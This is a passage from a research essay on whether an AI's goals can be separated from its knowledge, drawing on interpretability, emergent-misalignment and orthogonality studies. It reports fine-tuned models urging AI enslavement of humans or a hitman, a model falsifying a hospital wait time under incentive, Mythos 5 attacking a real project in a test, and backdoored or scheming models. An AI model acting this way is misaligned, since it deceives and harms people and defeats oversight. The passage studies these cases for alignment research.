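For three features in two dimensions, this is 0.25, the square of −0.5. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, it is about 0.00009, so a typical overlap can be as small as 0.01. One unit of a feature then shifts another feature's reading by about 0.01 instead of 0.5, although these shifts can add up when many features are present.

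### Shared neurons and separate directions

In the two-dimensional layer, the three readings always add up to 0, so raising A's lowers B's, C's or both. If A were a goal and B and C were facts, strengthening the goal would lower the reading of at least one fact. The same edit in a layer with thousands of dimensions might barely affect any particular fact.

Unrelated features can share neurons without their directions overlapping. Suppose feature P raises two neurons by 0.7 each, while feature Q raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7. Both neurons respond to both features, but the dot product of the two directions is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so adding 0.7 to both neurons raises P's reading by about 1 and leaves Q's unchanged. Similarly, a goal could involve thousands of neurons and still be a direction that researchers can change on its own. The small transformers that Shai and colleagues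 trained kept five processes apart in this way, using nearly perpendicular directions.

It also matters that superposition suits rare features. A lasting objective would affect almost everything an agent does, so it wouldn't be rare. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, common features either got a dimension to themselves or went unstored. By analogy, a network might keep an important objective clear of superposition, if it represents the objective as a feature at all. (The toy networks had no goals, so this is only an analogy.)

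### What sparse autoencoders can and can't find

Researchers usually don't know in advance which features a network represents. One way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. Each direction has a unit called a latent, which determines how much of that direction to add. A common version of training minimises

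(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total activity of the latents)

where λ sets how strongly the autoencoder prefers to use few latents. Applied to the 120-degree example, a successful autoencoder would have three latents, one each for A, B and C.

The preference for few active latents can also produce the wrong features. One such error is called absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of one latent for female names and another for "Lily". If both were active whenever "Lily" appeared, the penalty would count two latents. The autoencoder can reduce the count to one by having the "Lily" latent also encode that the name is female, so the general latent comes to mean "female name except Lily". In another error, called splitting, the autoencoder learns separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a case with two latents,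 that two common ways of enforcing sparsity favour these errors over the correct features when both reconstruct the activations equally well.

Reconstructing activations well is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but came close to only three of the directions. Another kind recovered 99.9% of the directions under the same conditions, so the result depends heavily on the autoencoder's design.

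Korznikov and colleagues also froze an autoencoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of it on a real language model. They tested whether a language model could use a description of each latent to predict when that latent would be active. The autoencoder with frozen directions scored 0.87 and a fully trained one scored 0.90, so a convincing description of a latent doesn't establish that training found a meaningful direction.

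Autoencoders haven't been especially good at controlling models either. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on a scale from 0 to 2. Autoencoder latents averaged 0.165, while the difference between average activations with and without a concept scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Better methods of choosing latents have since narrowed the gap with prompting but haven't closed it.

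These are mostly limits of the autoencoder. Absorption can happen even when a network's true features are at right angles, with no superposition. If an autoencoder splits "honesty" into 20 latents, the network may have 20 separate habits, or it may have one feature that the autoencoder has split. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under a natural version of the assumption that features are directions, there is only one correct way to divide the activations into features. The paper acknowledges that such a strong conclusion could be taken as a reason to doubt the assumption.

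### Stronger signs of entanglement

Superposition would be better evidence against separable goals if edits to a goal regularly damaged something else. Shi and colleagues report that, in models of brain recordings, researchers could change some medical concepts selectively but couldn't suppress either age or signs of disease without affecting the other. In another case they describe, the editing method caused the damage. Methods that used latents to erase concepts from image generators produced visible flaws in 43–61% of images, compared with 1–2% for the unedited generators. For one of these methods, the share fell from 57% to 16% when researchers used the latents only to find the relevant parts of the image and then replaced those parts. The latents had identified the concept well enough, but changing them had moved the activations outside their normal range.

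Shared computation is a more basic problem, because a goal and a skill could have perpendicular directions in one layer and still depend on the same weights in the next. For example, the Sokoban network's attraction to targets comes partly from the weights that start its routes, so replacing that attraction would probably mean rewriting part of the planner.

Some features may not be single directions either. Researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. If a network represented goals along a curve like this, adding more of one direction would soon produce a representation that doesn't correspond to any goal. An edit that followed the curve might still work.

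### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce a deeper disorder, which they call fractured entangled representation. A concept is fractured if the network represents it in several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts, as in Csordás and colleagues' networks, which learned addition twice. A concept is entangled if changing it also changes things that should be independent of it. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts apart.

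The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which of 15 images would be the parents of the next generation. Each image was drawn by a small network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues kept the layout of the skull network, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture. The two networks' pictures look identical.

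Because the input is just a position, the researchers could draw the activity of every neuron as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and particular neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. Every weight they varied in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

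Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network might be equally well organized along directions that don't line up with its neurons, like features P and Q. They looked at the main directions of variation in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained network's skull still broke up.

They suspect that the order of learning mattered. Picbreeder users found symmetry first, then a face, then a skull, whereas gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start. The breeding algorithm probably isn't the whole explanation, because earlier researchers who used a version of it to reproduce a chosen picture got much more bloated networks.

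The experiment's main weakness as evidence about broadly competent networks is that the trained network learned only one picture. It never had to draw a second skull with a wider mouth, so nothing in its training rewarded a separate control for the mouth. The arguments for modules and planners depend on variety in what a network has to do. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on trillions of skulls would eventually unify what it had learned, but leave the question open.

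Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models consists mostly of tasks that a model could do in one context but not another. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They call such behaviour suggestive. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but it could have learned either a single method of counting or more separate ones. The examples are also from old models, and a model could fail with apes simply because it is bad at drawing their hands.

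Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better when training includes an extra reward. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to rebuild the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for making them easy to rebuild. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons. They also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, arithmetic with only 97 possible answers. With ordinary training, a typical transformer learned the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve examples it hadn't seen. The most effective version of the new method cut the time needed to solve unseen examples by a factor of about 12. So ordinary training can reach a general solution, but it may do so long after it has found a patchwork that fits the training examples.

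If an aim such as honesty were fractured, changing a model's behaviour in medical conversations might not affect its behaviour in coding. If the aim were entangled, the change might also make the model worse at medicine. Some direct evidence comes from training language models to behave badly in a single area.

### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. It then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated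 questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Several control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Training on secure code did not have a similar effect.
- Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching.
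- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.

The effect also appeared when models were trained on number sequences instead of code, using sequences from a model that had been told to be evil. It appeared mainly when the test questions had a similar format to the training data.

### Entangled values or a shared disposition

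One interpretation is that a model's values are entangled with its skills, so training a skill also changes the values. Betley and colleagues describe the ability to write insecure code as "closely intertwined" with the broader misbehaviour. When they tracked Qwen models through training, the models' coding changed before misalignment was measurable, but their coding ability kept improving afterwards. They concluded that stopping training early would not be enough to solve the problem.

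Superposition could explain how this happens. According to Shi and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features that overlap with it. In several models, data that caused misalignment involved features closer to harmful ones. Removing the half of a mixed dataset closest to toxic features reduced a small Gemma model's misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing examples at random, but only about as well as having a language model choose what to remove.

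*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for weights. All the fine-tuning it tested made the model more harmful, and the most dangerous datasets changed the weights most in directions important to the model's safe behaviour.

However, the control experiments are evidence against the idea that the skill itself corrupts the values. A model trained to write insecure code on request needs the same skill as one trained to do so secretly, but only the second became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply. The second model's training examples fit an assistant that wants to harm its users, and the model may learn to be that assistant.

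This leads to the opposite interpretation, that the training shifted something like a compact disposition in the model, which would explain why the effect spreads. If good conduct consisted of thousands of unconnected habits, as a simple version of the shallow-circuits proposal might suggest, training on code should mostly have changed the habits for code. A shared disposition is more like the map agent's note, which affects the agent's moves almost everywhere.

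Several groups have found internal features that control the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the latents tested, it was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four models. This made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment.

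Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three copies of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much they contributed to a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

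| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were at least as coherent as before. But the test used only nine prompts, and the copies may share heads because they all started from the same model.

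A disposition that researchers can find and reverse should also be separable from the narrow behaviour that triggered it. In the post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, some of the researchers who developed the bad-advice datasets report that it is. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine, and the model then gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), found that the general solution was more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. This looks like the compression argument applied to conduct, since "be harmful" is a simpler change than "be harmful, but only about medicine".

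The two interpretations are partly compatible. Training can entangle values with a skill, because the same examples change both, but the values can still have their own direction that researchers can change afterwards. The spread of bad behaviour shows that the model's conduct in different areas is connected, but the connection could be a shared disposition or many small overlaps.

The evidence for a single disposition is also more mixed than the steering results suggest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed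 in length. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

Even a single, easily edited disposition might not be an objective. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends a hitman in one conversation and praises Nazis in another is acting in character, but it isn't obviously working towards any outcome. In this respect a persona feature resembles a task code, except that it affects the model's behaviour across many tasks. Researchers could use the test suggested for task codes here too, by blocking a steered agent's first attempt to do harm and seeing whether it finds another way.

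## How much separation "understanding without caring" requires

A model that suggests hiring a hitman has probably not forgotten that murder is wrong. Cases like this make it natural to say that an AI could understand human values without caring about them, where "caring" means only that the values shape what the system pursues. The argument for this claim has two premises:

1. A system can represent human values accurately.
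2. What the system pursues can vary while that representation stays accurate.

If both are true, understanding human values does not guarantee caring about them.

Few people dispute that AI systems can represent human values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats this as reassuring, citing an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. But this understanding is reassuring only if the models act on it.

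This conclusion, like the orthogonality thesis, is only about what is possible, not what training is likely to produce. Even the strong form of the thesis, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, is about possibility. It adds only that an intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim about what is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice.

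### One state, two readings

The premise that a network's goals can vary while its knowledge stays accurate doesn't require goals and knowledge to be in different places. Suppose a network's activations are h = (1, 2) when it processes a plan. One set of weights, u = (1, 1), measures how much the plan would hurt someone. Another set, v = (1, −1), determines what the network does. It goes ahead if v · h is positive and refuses if v · h is negative.

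harm = h · u = 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

action = h · v = 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

The network recognises the harm and refuses. Both readings use both activations, so neither activation belongs to the network's knowledge or to its goals.

| Change | Harm reading | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 (refuse) |
| Reverse v to (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 (go ahead) |
| Change h to (2, 2) | 4 | 0 (undecided) |
| Change h to (2, 1) | 3 | 1 (go ahead) |

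Reversing v produces a network that estimates the harm as accurately as before but no longer refuses. Changing h to (2, 2) also stops the network from refusing, but it raises the estimate of the harm as well. A network can therefore know about a harm without caring about it even when both depend on a shared representation, but an arbitrary change to that representation won't necessarily affect only one of them.

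Changing h to (2, 1) has the same effect on this plan as reversing v, so a change in the earlier layers that produce h could also make the network go ahead. This counts against the objection that v is itself a separate part. If the network calculates its action from the harm reading itself, for example by always taking the negative of that reading, the two readings can't vary independently, and the network could not recognise the harm and be indifferent to it.

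A system can't care about something it can't represent, because v can only respond to what h contains. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes this point against the orthogonality thesis, arguing that a world model can be too simple to contain some goals. But this dependence doesn't rule out a system that represents something without caring about it.

### Judging and acting in language models

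In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a similar arrangement in the language model OLMo-3. The model learned to represent moral content in pretraining, but its mechanism for refusing harmful requests came mostly from later training and used only a small part of that content. Changing the refusal mechanism barely affected the model's moral judgements. In a Llama model, however, refusals drew on much broader moral content.

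A second study, *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compared what models judge to be right with what they choose to do. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires an average below 30. OLMo-3 consistently picked the honest figure when asked which one Dana should enter, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

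The study focused on scenarios in which the model's judgement was stable and it took the wrong action at least 15% of the time. In 19% of these, it usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the incentive was absent. (These are not overall rates, because the model's own behaviour determined which scenarios counted.)

The clearest evidence that pursuits can vary comes from two chat models that Meta and the research institute Ai2 trained from the same Llama-3.1 weights. In Meta's model, incentives raised the probability of choosing the wrong action by 2.8 percentage points more than they raised the probability of judging it right. In Ai2's model, Tulu 3, the difference was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect is small, but both models started with the same pretrained knowledge, so later training must have caused the difference between them.

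Some of the gap between the models' judgements and their actions comes from acting without reasoning first. When Meta's model and OLMo-3 reasoned about the stakes before acting, the gap narrowed. But concern for the people affected may not be the reason. In scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule.

The gap can be much larger in more capable models. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the episode in simulation, with increasing evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. As the evidence increased, the model said more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person,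 but it attacked just as often.

This doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was considering the harm while it attacked. It often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers say may be motivated reasoning. Across the models that attacked, only 11–57% of the attacks involved any explicit reasoning about harm. The researchers also suggest that alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In the linear example, the question and the task would then produce different values of h. A model could answer well and act badly because it fails to use its knowledge during the task, rather than because it uses that knowledge but doesn't care.

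*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they act as autonomous agents. The gap may be small in simple dilemmas. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models' own decisions matched what they judged morally right, even though they expected people to decide differently.

### Claims that need more separation

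Some arguments about AI risk rely on stronger claims than the possibility of understanding without caring. The table sorts these claims by the grade of separation they need (computable, readable, editable or replaceable).

| Claim | What has to be true | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| A system could understand human values and not act on them | Its pursuits can change while its knowledge stays accurate | Grade 1: the difference only has to show in behaviour |
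| A system with hidden aims would do as well in training as a sincere one | Its skills work equally well whichever aim they serve | The competence in grade 4, but no editable goal |
| A small change to the weights could redirect a system with its competence intact | A few weights control the goal, and the skills carry over to the new one | Grade 3, plus competence at the new goal |
| Someone could find the system's goal and replace it with any other | The goal is in an identifiable place that accepts arbitrary contents | Grade 2 to find it and grade 4 to replace it |

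Carlsmith questions the claim about hidden aims by imagining two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to earn money for animal charities. Fred cares about neither the animals nor the money, but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better. Bob has a good reason to work hard, but his compassion affects what he notices and how he moves, so he will handle the animals less roughly and horror will distract him.

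If an AI's values affect its skills like this, training can work against hidden aims even if no one detects them. Suppose Fred moves 100 animals an hour and Bob moves 95. An employer who looks only at output will prefer Fred without knowing Bob's motives. Training likewise strengthens whatever raises the score, so it might gradually weaken an aim that gets in the way of the task.

However, the disadvantage may be small or absent in many jobs. Carlsmith mentions spies who work in governments they despise, and people who work at hedge funds to give the money away. An AI's hidden aims might interfere even less with a task such as proving a theorem, because little in the task is relevant to those aims.

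Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives two other reasons to think that scheming would be hard to learn. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when a subtle cue suggests that it could escape. As with the shallow-circuits proposal, the point about long chains has less force for models that write out their reasoning. On the point about subtle cues, Reblitz-Richardson cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which models kept a behaviour tied to a trigger through later safety training. This shows that a network can hold such a behaviour, but the researchers had trained it in deliberately.

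The claim about small weight changes has some support from Craftax, where transplanting at most 1% of an agent's weights changed what it pursued. This worked only for goals that a copy of the agent had practised. John Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search depends on the strongest claim in the table.

### The case that knowing and caring come together

A goal reductionist can object that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, because asking whether a system knows human values but doesn't care about them already treats its knowledge and its goals as separate. Suppose instead that a model's understanding of kindness consists of thousands of heuristics for responding to people who are grieving, frightened or lonely, and that these same heuristics make it behave kindly. If training removed them, the model would lose its understanding along with its kindness, so there might be no version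 of it that understood kindness just as well but didn't care about it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb values and knowledge together, because they learn from text whose writers mostly express values that their readers share. Heylighen thinks the combination is also necessary for intelligence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many for any system to score against a goal. Language models avoid this problem by considering only plausible continuations, and the values they have absorbed help determine what counts as plausible. On this view, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using people as raw material. Forcing it to ignore everything except paperclips would make it less intelligent, because it would lose its sense of what is relevant.

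Heylighen is right that no intelligent system can consider every option, but a sense of relevance doesn't have to include concern for people. A burglar needs to know which details of a house matter, but doesn't need to care about the people who live there. Chess networks pick out promising moves without any human values. A model trained on human text also has to predict the words of cruel and dishonest people. Llama 3.3 70B could answer as Bernie Sanders or as Donald Trump, so a model can represent values that it isn't acting on.

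Even if pretraining produces both u and v from the same data, later training could still reverse v. When researchers trained models on insecure code, the models behaved much worse in conversations unrelated to code. It seems unlikely that they had lost their knowledge of what people value in all of those areas.

The argument also doesn't depend on the hidden structure it is accused of assuming. It needs only two kinds of behaviour: how a system answers questions about values, and what it does when it has other options. Both could come from a tangle of heuristics. Humans have messy goals, and some use a fine understanding of other people's feelings to manipulate those people.

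The objection is stronger for practical understanding than for answers to ethical questions. Bob pays attention to how the animals feel, so he would probably notice a sick one before Fred did. Similarly, a model that stopped responding to distress might gradually get worse at detecting it. Researchers could test this by training a model to behave callously and measuring whether it still recognises subtle signs of distress in what people write. If its recognition got worse as its behaviour became more callous, that would be good evidence that the two depend on the same heuristics.

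*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* takes a position in between. It finds the case for orthogonality strong for a system's final goal but weak for the way the system pursues that goal. A model could have a final goal unrelated to human welfare and still have habits of honesty and restraint. Whether it counted as caring would then depend on how well it kept those habits when they conflicted with the goal.

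### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, raises a different objection. It accepts that an AI could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, but denies that intelligence will keep serving whatever goal it started with. It argues against expecting a reflective, self-improving AI to remain committed to a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training, such as making paperclips.

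The post's main reason is that keeping such a goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. The AI has to translate "paperclip" into new terms whenever its understanding of physics changes. It also has to keep treating the goal as final after discovering that it arose by accident, and to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake avoid these disadvantages and should eventually win. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* had made a similar argument, comparing an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point.

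Better knowledge can force even the map agent to revise its goal, although the goal is stored separately. Suppose the agent replaces its ten-by-ten map with a more detailed one that divides each square into four. Its note of the goal square now covers four squares, so something has to determine which of them counts as the goal. But the agent has to revise only one note while drawing a map of 400 squares, so updating the goal could take little work compared with learning.

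Critics said the post was attacking a view nobody held. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and they thought competition would obviously favour some goals over others. They also considered shifts in an AI's concepts a familiar problem. Defenders answered that people often cite the thesis when arguing about what real AIs will probably want, a question it doesn't address.

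The argument from competition also has gaps. An AI that wants paperclips can pursue intelligence as a means, as the post acknowledges, and may compete nearly as well as one that values intelligence for its own sake. A commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, so competition could favour huge numbers of simple agents. The post treats lock-in as the crux: an AI with a narrow goal might gain a decisive advantage and then shut out all rivals. It replies that staying in control would also take great intelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the goal would change once there was no competition.

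Even if the post is right, the winning AI would care about intelligence and not about people, so it could still understand human values without sharing them. Producing an AI that cares about people would require a different selection pressure. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that slow development might provide it, if people deleted AIs that tried to act in misaligned ways. This would work only if the AIs weren't deceptive, which raises again the question of how well a system with hidden aims would perform.

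### If goals are messy

People who worry about uncaring AI can accept that goals are messy and still hold that understanding doesn't guarantee caring. They would have to argue separately that a schemer could match a sincere model in training, or that a small change could turn one into the other. They would also lose a possible remedy, since nobody could make a messy system safe by writing human values into a goal slot.

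Their opponents could say that training a messy system in good conduct shapes its habits and skills together, which might make the conduct harder to remove. But habits may not extend to unfamiliar situations, as Mythos 5's behaviour on a long task suggests. Further training could also accidentally weaken them. When h changed from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the network stopped refusing even though v had not changed.

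*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests a safeguard against this in small artificial worlds. As a network learns, the internal representation behind its judgements of harm changes. The method accepts a proposed update only if a new set of reading weights, within a size limit, could recover all the required judgements by a safe margin. In the linear example, weights of (0.5, −1) would bring the action back to −1 after h becomes (2, 2). But if an update gave a harmless reply and a harmful one the same h, no reading weights could distinguish them.

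The protected networks completed all 270 test conversations without a harmful word. But Balogh had supplied the definition of harm, and the worlds were small enough to check exhaustively. A language model is used in far too many situations for its developers to list every judgement that an update has to preserve.
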